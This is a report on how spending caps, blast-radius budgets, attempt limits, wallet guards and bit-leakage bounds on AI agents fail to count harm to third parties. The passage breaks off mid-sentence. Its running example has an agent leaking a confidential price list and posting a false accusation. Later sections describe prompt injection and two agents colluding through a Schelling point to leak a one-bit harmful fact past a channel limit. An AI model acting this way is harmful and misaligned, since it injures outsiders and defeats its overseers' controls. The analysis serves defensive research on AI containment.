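# Harms that limits on an AI agent's losses do not count

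## What a limit on an agent's losses counts

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a command line, an email account or a payment card. Agents now write software, answer customers and buy things, and they make mistakes in all these tasks. Many schemes for running agents therefore limit the losses a mistake can cause. The agent acts through an interface where a program keeps a running count of the money spent, the data sent or the permissions used, and blocks any action that would take the count over a limit. The limit does not restrict harms that the program does not count, so an agent can give away a trade secret or ruin a stranger's reputation and still finish its job well under the limit.

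### Agents, principals and meters

Definitions of "agent" vary. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) require a system to have all four of these properties: it works with little human oversight, breaks a broad goal into its own steps, has tools that change things outside itself, and can handle incomplete instructions. The tools matter most for losses because they let an agent do damage directly. A chatbot, as Staufer and colleagues point out, often does harm through a person who acts on its output.

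The agent's *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, usually its owner or user. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, find that computer scientists consider two parties, the agent and whoever gives it a goal, while agency law also covers the outsider with whom the agent deals. *Third party* here means, more broadly, anyone the agent affects who is neither its principal nor its developer, including people who never deal with it.

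The difference affects who pays. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a human agent who has authority to spend $100 on a courier but spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 himself, whereas software has no money to pay with. Agency law also stops a principal from keeping the gains of an agent's dealings while disowning the harm, because outsiders would otherwise refuse to deal with agents. A spending cap has no such rule. It is an arrangement between an owner and a program, and the loss it limits is normally the owner's.

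A *meter* is the mechanism that records or charges for an agent's actions, in dollars, bits, permissions used or some other unit. Commercial meters already exist. Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, describes a system built with the payments firm Stripe in which an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider unless its owner raises the limit. Cloudflare also lists an allowance, an allow list and a maximum transaction size as controls for its agent wallets. The *metered channel* consists of those routes from the agent to the world whose use the meter records. A *containment bound* is a guarantee that the loss an agent can cause, as measured at a given interface, stays below a stated amount. The main difficulty with such a bound is that it does not cover losses the interface does not measure.

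### Why owners want a cap

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars by the end of the day. The agent misreads the parameters, makes an unauthorised leveraged bet, and loses the money. Better training makes such errors rarer but cannot make them impossible, because language models are stochastic and can produce different outputs from the same request. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, describe a "guarantee gap" between the probable reliability that safety techniques offer and the firm assurance that users want before they hand over anything valuable.

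A low failure rate is not enough when an agent does many tasks. If an agent fails one task in a thousand, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 percent. The owner has to expect five failures on average, and so needs to know how large each can get. If none can cost more than $500, the expected loss is at most $2,500. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) restricts the word *safety* to bounded severity when failures occur, a sense that has little to do with good behaviour.

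Prompt injection strengthens the case for limits. In this kind of attack, someone plants instructions in a web page, email or CV that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never fully prevent this, because a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He recommends deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary program rules outside the model that constrain what the system can do. In *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI likewise wants designs that limit the impact of manipulation even when some attacks succeed.

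Engineers have long worked this way with machinery they cannot fully trust. The control rods of a nuclear reactor drop under gravity when active control fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise. Moon and Varshney draw both comparisons in *Containment Verification* (2026), and they are among the researchers who have formally proved that an agent's software enforces certain limits. The limit proved in *Bounded Agents* (2026) is a ceiling on damage minus the budget already consumed. An older, everyday version is least privilege, one of the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which gives every program only the access its job requires so that an accident or error can do less damage. Least privilege is also the first of the ten principles for agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus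 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

A cap on losses lets an owner delegate to an agent without trusting it. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, has a "full-auto" mode, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) attributes to its sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that limits the damage. Hua and colleagues expect that without a cap, sensible users will keep agents on low-stakes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that even leading agents are unreliable enough to hamper deployment in many settings, and *Bounded Loops* (2026) treats a spending limit set before the run as a current commercial requirement.

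The more tightly an agent is contained, the less it can do, so its owner has good reason to limit only the few quantities he worries about. Money is the obvious one, because it is easy to count and it belongs to him.

### A $500 cap and a $40 purchase

Suppose a small manufacturer sets an agent to buy packaging and caps its spending at $500. The agent buys $40 worth of boxes. While looking for a better price it emails a supplier's confidential price list to the supplier's rival. It also posts a public review that accuses another firm of selling counterfeit goods, which is false. Write the total harm as

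$$H = L + U$$

where L is the metered loss and U is the *unmetered harm*, all the harm that the meter does not record, whoever suffers it and whatever route it took. Here L is $40, which is 8 percent of the cap. If the supplier loses $20,000 of business and the accused firm loses $15,000 (both figures are invented), then U is $35,000 and H is $35,040. The containment bound has held perfectly. Someone who audited the agent's account would find nothing wrong.

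The cap L ≤ $500 implies that H ≤ $500 + U, but it does not limit U, and lowering the cap does not change that. With a $50 cap, the agent still buys its boxes and sends both messages. With a $0 cap, it cannot buy the boxes, but it still sends the messages because they are free.

A limit on L would also limit H if harm were expensive to cause. Suppose every $10 of unmetered harm cost the agent at least $1 of metered spending. Then U could not exceed 10L, and total harm could not exceed 11 × $500, or $5,500. Some harms work roughly this way, such as buying up goods to create a shortage. But an email can do $20,000 of damage with no metered spending, so no fixed ratio covers it. The other way to limit H is to limit U directly, which requires a way to measure U. A *harm bound* is a limit on the worst total damage, rather than on spending, access or bits, and the manufacturer in the example does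 not have one.

The cap may not even limit the owner's own losses. If the supplier sues him for breach of confidence and wins $20,000, he loses $20,040 under a $500 cap. The cap doesn't count the damages because he pays them through his lawyer, months later, and not from the agent's account. Liability is meant to bring unmetered harm back to the owner and so give him a reason to prevent it, but somebody has to trace the harm to its cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how hard this can be when a misleading web page, the search that fetched it, the model that followed it and the owner who granted the authority jointly produce one bad order.

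The cap still works for the error most people have in mind, an agent that buys the wrong thing or pays too much, because L is then most of H. Banks also help. Riedl and Desai point to credit limits, which block some bad purchases, and chargebacks, which can reverse others. Hua and colleagues would also have an underwriter reimburse the user when certain jobs go wrong, but their model of loss, too, covers only monetary assets, and it compensates only the user.

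### Three ways harm goes uncounted

A limit on an agent's losses can fail to count harm because it uses the wrong unit, because it doesn't cover the route by which the harm occurs, or because the quantity it measures has changed. This division is original to this report, and the later sections follow it.

*Wrong unit* means that the meter records the action but measures something other than the harm. It counts the email with the price list as one message costing $0.

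*Uncovered route* means that the effect reaches the world outside the metered channel. The manufacturer's meter covers payments and email but not the browser, which the agent uses to post its accusation. The route can also run through people, as when an agent persuades a clerk to do something with the clerk's own login.

*Changed quantity* means the agent alters the thing the owner limited. For example, an agent with $500 in its account opens a line of credit with a supplier and can now commit $5,000.

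The distinction matters because each problem needs a different repair. An uncovered route has to be closed or metered. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic rule, *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Applied to agents, it becomes the assumption that every effect the agent has on the world passes through the checked interface, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. But a system could satisfy that assumption and still let the price list go, because the email did pass through the interface and the meter assigned it a loss of zero. Repairing a wrong unit takes a better measure of harm, which may not exist. If the quantity changes, a limit that was right when the owner set it no longer works, so somebody has to check it again as the agent's means grow. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that people who attend only to the protection mechanisms,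 especially ones that no attacker could beat even in principle, may trust the whole system too much.

### Five kinds of harm

Damage to people outside a transaction, which economists call an externality, is the broadest kind of harm that a loss limit leaves out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent placing one order, which changes the vendor's book, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and may change the danger to workers if the product is safety-critical. None of these people took part in the decision to let the agent order. The limit usually misses such harm because it counts only the price to the buyer. Riedl and Desai discuss bots that reserve restaurant tables in order to resell them, where a no-show costs the restaurant a table's takings and may cost the bot's owner nothing. The restaurant also cannot adjust the bot's loss limit. *When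 Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the general point that the party who grants an agent permission is often not the party who needs a remedy.

Leaked information also goes uncounted, mostly because limits use the wrong unit. A limit in dollars doesn't measure the loss of secrets. A *leakage bound*, which limits how many bits of confidential data can leave a system, comes closer, but a password and a lunch order can take up the same number of bits. Other leaks go uncounted because they take a route the limit doesn't cover. An observer who sees only the pattern of a system's activity, not its contents, can sometimes work out part of what the system holds.

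A false accusation does its damage through its readers, who repeat it, cancel orders and write to their own customers. Deleting the original post does not remove the copies. The readers' actions don't pass through the agent's interface, so harm to a reputation usually belongs under the uncovered route, even when the original post went through a metered tool.

Persuasion gets around the limit in the same way, but more completely, because another person carries out the harmful act. An agent can write a convincing email to an accounts clerk, who then makes a payment from a different account, and the meter counts only the email. A checker that examines what an action does, but not whether its words are true, has no basis for blocking the email. Moon and Varshney therefore place truthfulness and non-deception outside the scope of their guarantee.

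An agent that acquires new resources, such as a server, has not yet hurt anyone, but it could use them to cause harm later. The limit counts only what the resources cost, and what the agent can do with them depends very little on their price. In the system Cloudflare describes, an agent that starts with no Cloudflare account can end up with an account, an access token for issuing commands to it, a domain name and a working application on the public internet, all within the default limit. The owner has to accept the terms of service and may have to approve some steps. The limit also applies to each provider separately, so an agent that signs up with five can spend $500 a month without exceeding any $100 cap.

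## Proofs that cap an agent's losses, and what they assume

A spending cap depends on the program that enforces it. Several researchers have therefore proved that particular designs keep some quantity under a limit, whatever the agent's model does. The four proofs discussed here concern limits on the resources an agent can reach, the number of attempts it makes, the money that leaves a wallet, and the chance that listed events occur. None of them limits total harm, as their authors mostly acknowledge.

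### What a delegated agent can reach

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents, along with some of their own permissions. Xabier Muruaga, an independent researcher, wanted to guarantee that a sub-agent under an attacker's control can reach no more than the agent that appointed it. In *Bounded Agents*, every resource r, such as a database or the ability to send outside email, has a "blast" score from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could do. Each agent i in the chain has a set of permitted resources Rᵢ, a ceiling βᵢ and a running total cᵢ of the budget consumed so far. It can reach

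$$\text{Reach}_i = R_i \cap \{\, r : \text{blast}(r) \le \beta_i - c_i \,\}$$

Suppose the ceiling is 0.6 and the agent has consumed 0.2. That leaves 0.4, so the agent can use a permitted resource with a score of 0.3 but not one with a score of 0.5.

Muruaga proves by induction along the chain that Reachᵢ is always a subset of Reachᵢ₋₁. A handover can remove permissions or lower the ceiling, but not the reverse, and the sub-agent inherits the budget its parent has already consumed. Neither part of the definition can therefore grow at any handover. By default, the ceiling falls to 70 percent of its previous value each time. In the example, a sub-agent would have a ceiling of 0.42 with 0.2 already consumed, leaving 0.22, so it could no longer use the resource with a score of 0.3.

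This proof works for any scores, as long as every agent in the chain uses the same ones. An administrator could give every resource a score of zero and the theorem would still hold, though each agent could then reach everything it had permission to use. Muruaga writes that the specific values affect only how tight the bound is, which is true of the theorem, but the theorem is connected to damage only through those values.

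The organisation that runs the agent assigns the scores when it deploys the system. The default formula is

$$\text{blast} = 0.4 \times \text{scope} + 0.4 \times \text{irreversibility} + 0.2 \times \text{sensitivity}$$

where scope reflects how many people and systems a misuse would affect, and sensitivity reflects how confidential the data is. In Muruaga's sample scores, outside email gets 0.7, 1.0 and 0.5 on the three factors, which gives 0.78. A calendar entry gets 0.14 overall and a production database 0.88. The weights are a judgement about how much one kind of damage matters against another, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) objects that fixed exchange rates of this sort hide "a value judgement inside a constant".

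The scores mostly reflect the organisation's own losses. The organisation derives the ceiling from its business-impact analysis, in which it estimates what various disruptions would cost it. Muruaga sets out to protect enterprise data, tools, cloud resources, communication channels, accounts and the audit trail. Someone could count a supplier among the affected parties, but the method does not require the organisation to consult the supplier. *Owner-Harm* (2026) formally defines harm from the owner's side. An agent causes owner-harm if its actions leave the owner with lower utility than before, so a leak that ruins a supplier but leaves the owner no worse off does not meet the definition.

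The manufacturer's purchasing agent leaked a supplier's price list and posted a false review. A ceiling of 0.6 would have prevented the leak by blocking all outside email, but the agent also could not have asked anyone for a quote. If the manufacturer raises the ceiling to 0.8, a request for a quote and an email with the price list each count as 0.78, so the ceiling allows either one.

Muruaga's second theorem handles this better. The owner lists pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session, such as reading confidential documents and sending outside email. If the list includes at least one necessary pair for every prohibited outcome, no sequence of permitted actions can produce such an outcome. The proof is by contradiction. Producing the outcome would require both actions in a pair, but the checker would have recorded whichever came first and refused the other. This would catch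 the price list if somebody had classified it as confidential. The guarantee depends heavily on the list of pairs being complete. In 544 simulated data thefts, the full list blocked every attempt, but when Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9 percent succeeded.

Muruaga states that both theorems assume nobody has compromised the servers that enforce the policy, and that the second covers only one session at a time. The system does not check the contents of each action or govern "whether a single authorized action is the right one", and the false review was a single authorised action.

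### A ceiling the owner can read before the run

Before starting an agent, its owner may want to know the most that the run can cost. *Bounded Loops*, by Varun Pratap Bhardwaj, Garima Singh and Arun Pratap Bhardwaj, gives such a limit for agents that work by repeated attempts. A bounded loop consists of a worker, a separate checker that the worker cannot edit, and a declared budget. The worker attempts the task, the checker accepts or rejects the result, and the loop ends at the first acceptance or when the attempts run out.

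Larger jobs link several loops together, and a step that fails can send work back to an earlier step for repair. If step v may make mᵥ attempts in each round, and the whole job may have R repair rounds, then the total number of attempts A satisfies

$$A \le (R+1)\sum_v m_v$$

A job with three steps, ten attempts per step and two repair rounds can make at most 3 × 30 = 90 attempts. The owner can calculate this limit from the configuration file before the job runs.

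The proof uses two numbers, the repair rounds left in the whole job and the attempts left in the current round. Each attempt lowers the second number. A repair refills it but lowers the first, which never goes up, so the process must eventually stop. The repair allowance must cover the whole job because, if each step had its own, two steps could send work back to each other forever without using up either allowance.

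A limit on attempts caps spending only if the owner also limits what each attempt costs. A companion proof bounds time. If the owner declares a ceiling of W seconds and the checker may take G seconds, the worker runs for at most W seconds and the whole run lasts at most W + G. In the released software G equals W, so a run with a ten-minute ceiling could take twenty minutes.

The authors then found that their software had not been enforcing the time ceiling. All 69 loops in their catalogue declared one, and the software validated it, displayed it and recorded it in the receipt. But it compared the ceiling with the clock only before each attempt. One loop with a 120-second ceiling ran a single attempt for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

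Fixing this revealed that 65 of the 69 loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, while the median attempt by a real agent took 48.3 seconds. Nobody had noticed because the demonstration worker finished in about 0.4 seconds. The authors also found that their theorem about tamper-evident records assumed a chain of digital fingerprints that the software did not write, an error that had persisted through four releases. They write, "A proof does not check that the object it quantifies over exists." For every declared limit, they now ask which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement.

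Other developers have made similar mistakes. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system in which an agent that delegates work also hands over part of its budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars. An early version did not enforce the dollar budget once it was exhausted, and a bug allowed a handover to increase the delegating agent's budget. The next version fixed both problems. The software still does not include model prices, so the application that uses it has to supply the dollar amounts.

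With enforcement in place, the limit on attempts in *Bounded Loops* is exact. In tests with a limit of ten, jobs that needed up to ten attempts took exactly the number they needed, and jobs that needed 12 or 16 stopped at ten. *Bounded Loops* claims to prove only that the job ends and that it never counts as done without the checker's approval. It does not claim that the approval is deserved, and in one test its checkers approved 14 of 60 samples of a new kind of deliberately broken work.

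The proof also assumes the worker can change only the files in the agent's workspace, so it does not account for emails. The manufacturer's agent could send both of its damaging messages during the first attempt, and the count would be one.

### A guard on each payment

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) deals with agents that control cryptocurrency wallets. Wallet software often simulates a transaction before signing it, but the state of the blockchain can change before the transaction executes, which Ghosh calls *state drift*. For example, a price may move, or the owner of a token may raise its transfer fee. The remedy is to attach conditions to the transaction so that the wallet cancels all of it if the result does not meet them.

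The conditions enforce a policy about losses. Let L be the *unexplained loss*, meaning value that leaves the wallet without either coming back as another asset or reaching an approved payee. Let V be the value sent out, apart from approved payments. In Ghosh's experiments a transaction had to satisfy

$$L \le 0.03\,V + 25$$

in dollars, and the losses in one session could not add up to more than $5,000. An agent that swaps $10,000 of one currency for another may therefore lose up to $325. Getting $9,800 back is acceptable, and getting $9,000 back is not.

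First, a solver, a program that searches for counterexamples, proves that every outcome meeting the attached conditions also satisfies the policy, at any price within 0.5 percent of the quoted one. The wallet then records its balances, carries out the transaction and checks the balances again in one indivisible operation, so nothing else can change in between. If the transaction completes, its outcome met the conditions and therefore satisfied the policy.

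Ghosh calls the table that sets out the limits of this guarantee the most important one in the paper. In condensed form:

| Status | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed for transactions that execute | Tracked assets stay within the loss policy; payees receive at least the amount credited to them; checked spending permissions do not exceed their simulated values; the wallet keeps ownership of its contracts. All of this holds under state drift. |
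| Limited but not prevented | Losses small enough to satisfy the policy, which only the session budget caps; changes within the permitted tolerance |
| Not covered | Assets the guard does not track; signatures given outside the blockchain; some transfers and permissions that the guard checks only in simulation; a wrong policy, wrong price range or dishonest token; an agent that holds the signing key itself |

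In tests, the guard prevented 131 of 140 harmful scenarios. All nine failures were series of trades in which each trade lost about 1.8 percent, which the policy allowed. The session budget limited the loss in each series to at most $4,760. Across all the scenarios, attackers gained $12.18 million from an unguarded wallet and $42,000 from a guarded one. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, and warns against treating the rates as a forecast for real attacks. The budget also counts ordinary fees as losses, and it refused nine of 200 legitimate transactions in a trial.

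"A correct proof of a weak policy is still weak," Ghosh writes. The weakness for third parties is in the definition of L, which counts no loss when a payment reaches an approved payee in full. An agent could buy $20,000 of defective brake parts from an approved supplier and L would be zero. L would also leave out the leaked price list and the false review, since neither moves anything in the wallet.

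### The chance of a listed event

*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to limiting harm itself. It uses a ledger, which is a list of harmful events fixed in advance. Before each action, a simple scoring program rates how risky the action looks. If the score is above a threshold, the agent stops and hands over to a person or a sandbox. The loss for a task is 1 if any listed event happened before the stop, and 0 otherwise.

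Counting harm by task matters because an agent can cause harm in every task even when few of its steps are harmful. If it takes 20 steps per task and leaks data in one of them, its harmful-step rate is only 5 percent. Yu and colleagues tested a gate that kept the harmful-step rate within a set limit. In three of the four settings they highlight, the share of tasks with a listed event was the same with the gate as without it, at 13.3 percent in two settings and 22.5 percent in the third.

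To set the threshold, the authors replay n logged tasks and choose the highest threshold at which

$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where Lᵢ is the loss on task i and α is the acceptable risk. With 492 logged tasks and α at 10 percent, at most 48 of them may contain a listed event. The theorem is that the chance of a listed event in the next task is then at most α, averaged over the possible sets of logged tasks.

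The proof relies on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the order of the tasks carries no information. Under this assumption, the next task is equally likely to be any of the 493 tasks in the combined set, so its expected loss is their average loss. The threshold rule keeps that average at or below α. The numerator includes an extra 1 because the new task hasn't been seen yet, so the calculation assigns it the largest possible loss. Exchangeability may fail if the agent later gets a different kind of work or attackers change their methods.

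The bound also limits only how often listed events happen, not how much harm each one does. With a 10 percent bound, an agent that performs 1,000 tasks could have a listed event in 100 of them on average, and the ledger counts losing a lunch order the same as losing a customer database. The paper itself states that the guarantee covers "not harm in every episode or harm outside the ledger".

The ledger in their experiments had five categories: privacy flows, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events. An event counted only if the agent carried out an instruction that an attacker had planted, or if specially marked private data reached an outside or financial destination. A false review that an agent posted through its own mistake would not count, and a leaked price list would count only if it carried the marker. Nobody has independently audited the ledger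 for errors.

### Everything has to pass through the checkpoint

All of these guarantees depend on some version of complete mediation. Muruaga assumes that every tool request goes through one gateway. Ghosh assumes that only the guard holds the signing key, and Yu and colleagues count only events in the agent's recorded actions.

In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) prove that a monitor keeps an agent's effects within an agreed contract if what they call the *effect observability assumption* holds. In their setting, every effect the agent has must be a network event, a file event or the running of a program, and the monitor must handle each one before it happens. The theorem assumes that the system describes each effect correctly, and that each effect reaches the monitor in time and cannot go ahead after a refusal. Anyone who applies the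 theorem to a real system has to show that both assumptions hold there.

The guarantee, which the authors call "deliberately scoped", does not cover information hidden in the timing or contents of permitted traffic, mistakes in writing the policy, or effects that bypass the monitor. Moon and Varshney have a similar condition in their proof, and leave faults in the operating system, the sandbox and the hardware to other safeguards.

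Even complete mediation would have let the supplier's price list through. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a checkpoint for agents' actions, does not guarantee that the recorded form of an action reflects "the real-world consequences of execution" or that the policy is correct. It says all authorisation systems share this limitation.

### The case for narrow theorems

One strength of these proofs is that they hold however the model behaves. In Moon and Varshney's proof, the model can take any action the interface allows, at any time and for any reason, so the result does not depend on the model's training or honesty and does not weaken as models become more capable. Few other safety methods have this property. A test shows only how a model behaved during the test, and a monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects how the model actually makes decisions.

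Many serious harms also require something that a cap can withhold. An agent cannot make a $50,000 transfer with $500, or delete a database it cannot reach. Moon and Varshney list unauthorised network traffic, theft of a model's weights, irreversible payments, destruction of files and tampering with monitoring systems as failures that have to cross the checked boundary. To simulate a fully compromised model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly into the agent's work. In all four simulated workplaces, attempts to send out data or money succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time without the safeguard and never with it. A safeguard can therefore keep someone's records from leaking even when its theorem is about permissions rather than privacy.

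Limits make an agent moderately less useful, and sometimes they may not make it less useful at all. Those in Muruaga's system lowered task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that a constrained agent completed 23 of 25 tasks and an unconstrained one completed 17. The unconstrained agent changed the wrong records twice, and the constrained agent never did. A test of 25 tasks is weak evidence that limits help an agent work, but it does count against the idea that they must make an agent much less useful.

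The defenders' best argument, though, is that nobody can list every harm. A theorem about total harm would need a complete list and a way to measure each item on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious programme of this kind, in which a verifier would use a mathematical model of the world to show that an AI system meets a safety specification, but the specification is the hard part. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, has also worked on upper bounds for the probability that an action violates a specification. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he lists open problems that include how to turn a specification in ordinary language into something whose probability a computer can estimate, and how to avoid underestimating harm without greatly overestimating it. Until somebody solves these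 problems, the defenders can reasonably say that it is more honest to prove a small theorem and list its exclusions than to make a large promise. Other engineers can also use the list to see which gaps they need to fill.

### How "bounded loss" comes to mean "bounded harm"

Critics can accept every theorem and still object that people will take "bounded loss" to mean "bounded harm". In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, said that many papers "substantially over-claim".

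The wording of the proofs gives the critics some support. Muruaga's theorem about delegation establishes that one set of resources lies inside another. The paper then states that if a sub-agent is compromised, "the damage is bounded by the scope and budget at that position". That follows only if the scores measure damage, which the theorem does not require. Terms such as "blast radius", "risk budget" and "harm ledger" also encourage readers to treat a limit on scores as a limit on damage. A purchasing manager who sees "maximum loss $500" on a control panel will probably never read the paper's section on limitations.

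The gap between what these proofs cover and the harm an agent can do is widest for persuasion. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the broader programme, including for AI systems that may be able to exploit human psychology. A critic commenting on the post asked how anyone would write a specification that rules out such exploitation. The narrow theorems leave persuasion out of scope, which is reasonable as mathematics, but it means an owner can have a valid proof for an agent that talks people into handing over their savings.

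A guarantee may also make people less careful. Another comment on the post argued that monitoring a running system "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" This goes too far, because a proof about payments is no reason to stop watching email, and Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox beneath their own verified layer. The worry that people will rely too much on a guarantee is still reasonable, but it remains a conjecture because none of these papers tested how owners interpret a stated bound. The closest thing to evidence is in *Bounded Loops*, whose authors saw a time limit in all 69 of their own configuration files and wrongly assumed that the software enforced it.

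The two sides could agree to state the unit and the route next to the number. "At most $500 in card payments; messages not counted" is as easy to prove as "maximum loss $500". The manufacturer would also have learned from the first wording that his supplier's price list had no protection.

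## Why a small leak can do great harm

The manufacturer in the running example could limit data instead of dollars, for instance by letting his agent send outsiders at most 100 bits of the supplier's confidential information. The full price list would not fit in 100 bits. But a rival who wants to underbid the supplier on one kind of box needs only one price, and any price from $0.00 to $10.23 fits in 10 bits.

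### Lampson's customer and the bill

Limits of this kind are much older than AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that someone else owns. The service has to read the data to do its job, but its owner must not learn it. Ordinary access controls do not help, because the customer has granted the access herself. Lampson used the term *confinement problem* for the task of preventing the service from leaking the data. He noted that a customer who gets wrong results can at least use them to support a claim for compensation, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

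The owner has to receive a copy of the bill. If the service calculates the amount, it could choose figures that carry some of the customer's data. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take further measures. He proposed letting the customer calculate the bill from the owner's published specifications, with the service free to refuse the job, much as purchase orders work in industry. Information can also escape through effects that were not meant to carry it, such as a program's load on the machine. Controlling these effects completely may take a lot of resources. If the customer will accept some leakage, Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit how much information they can carry.

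This advice became official practice in the United States. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) credits Lampson with introducing the idea of a *covert channel*, a route that carries information in violation of a system's security policy. The Defense Department's 1985 standard for secure computers includes *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which treats a rate below one bit per second as acceptable in most settings and a rate above 100 bits per second as high. The figure of 100 reflects the speed of computer terminals at the time, not an estimate of harm.

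Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, argued that capacity is a poor guide when the secret is short. Capacity is a long-run average, so a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first instant and only noise afterward has a capacity of zero. They wanted designers to state, alongside the capacity, how long a message they would tolerate leaking, how fast, and how accurately.

### A sender that chooses what to leak

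Moskowitz and Kang worried mainly about short messages, while Christian Schroeder de Witt, a researcher at Oxford, worries about who decides what the message contains. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts with a case where Lampson's best remedy is unavailable. Suppose the billing code sits inside an old proprietary program that the customer can neither rewrite nor run herself, and she can check only that the amount looks roughly right. She can no longer stop the leak completely, but she can calculate the most it could leak by multiplying the number of bits one bill can carry by the number of bills. If a bill can carry 10 bits, eight bills can leak 80.

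An ordinary program that leaks 80 bits does not select the most harmful 80. It is as likely to send part of someone's address as a credit score, and most such fragments are useless to the owner, so it is natural to treat a small leak as a small harm.

Schroeder de Witt then replaces the service and the owner with agents that can reason about consequences. Both know a lot about the world, including which facts about a person do the most damage. That lets them use a *Schelling point*, a choice that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out. Two friends who lose each other in a strange city may both head for the main station. In the same way, the two agents can settle on a question, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The message then has to carry only the answer, which may take a single bit.

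The leakage bound still holds in all of this. The customer's mistake would be to infer a limit on harm from it. If the data contains N bits, the limit is B bits, and leaking everything would do harm D, she might reason that

$$\text{harm} \le \frac{B}{N}\,D$$

This is true if every bit does the same harm. If some bits matter more than others, the formula gives at best the average harm from a sender that picks bits at random. A sender that understands the data can do far more harm.

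### Ten patients in a thousand

In a hypothetical example, a clinic keeps 1,000 patient records of 1 kilobyte each, or 8,000,000 bits in total. Ten of the patients, or one percent, could lose their jobs if their diagnosis became known. An outside service processes the records, and its owner wants to know who the ten are.

The *entropy* of a fact is the average number of bits needed to state it with the best possible code. For a yes-or-no fact that is true of a share p of people, it is

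$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With p = 0.01 this comes to 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.081 bits per person. The answer takes so few bits because it is nearly always "no". For 1,000 patients the total is about 81 bits, roughly 0.001 percent of the data. Even without an ideal code, somebody could number the patients from 0 to 999 and list the ten whose answer is "yes" in 100 bits, at 10 bits each.

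A leak could expose all ten patients even if 99.999 percent of the data never left the building, a figure that would probably reassure a clinic manager. Under the 1985 guideline, a leak of one bit per second is at the edge of what is acceptable in most settings, yet it would give away the whole list in 81 seconds. The guideline recommends being able to audit channels that leak faster than one bit every ten seconds, and at exactly that rate the list would take thirteen and a half minutes. The zero-capacity channel from Moskowitz and Kang would deliver it in the first instant.

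The classical reasoning works for an archive of the same size that holds sensor readings. A competitor would have to spend $8 million to collect the readings itself, and every leaked bit saves it the same $1. Leaking 81 bits does $81 of damage, and a limit of 800 bits keeps the damage to $800 however cunning the sender is, because no bits are worth more than others. At the clinic, if exposure costs each of the ten patients $100,000, leaking the 81-bit list does $1 million of damage, and the 800-bit limit is almost ten times the length of that list.

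### What would restore the limit on harm

Schroeder de Witt does not reject every argument from a small leak to a small harm. He accepts such an argument if the designer can also establish at least one of these conditions:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The channel carries fewer bits than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

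It is hard to show that a language-model agent is not strategic, because nobody has a complete specification of what a trained model will do. An agent without a strategy is unlikely to cause the worst leak, but it still could, for example if a simple bug sent out the diagnosis column by accident. A prompt injection attack can also supply a strategy to an agent that has none of its own. The attacker can choose the harmful fact and name it in the planted instructions, which also give the agent all the shared knowledge it needs.

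Shared knowledge is hard to take away from agents that can reason well about the world. Schroeder de Witt cites experiments in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games, although he calls some of the evidence preliminary. He also concedes that tools for controlling access are well developed, but tools for controlling what two agents both know are far less clear.

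A designer can at least calculate capacity, but can easily compare it with the size of the wrong fact. A limit of 50 bits at the clinic would keep the full list from getting out but still leave room for five patients' numbers. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question about one named patient. The limit therefore has to be lower than the size of the smallest fact that does serious harm, which for a yes-or-no fact means almost no leakage. Schroeder de Witt argues that a system doing useful work cannot reduce its leakage to zero.

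A theorem from information theory gives a more precise idea of when a limit on bits protects a secret. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, imagine somebody who wants to guess a fact U about the confidential data and sees a leak Y. They prove that if the leak is at most ℓ bits, then

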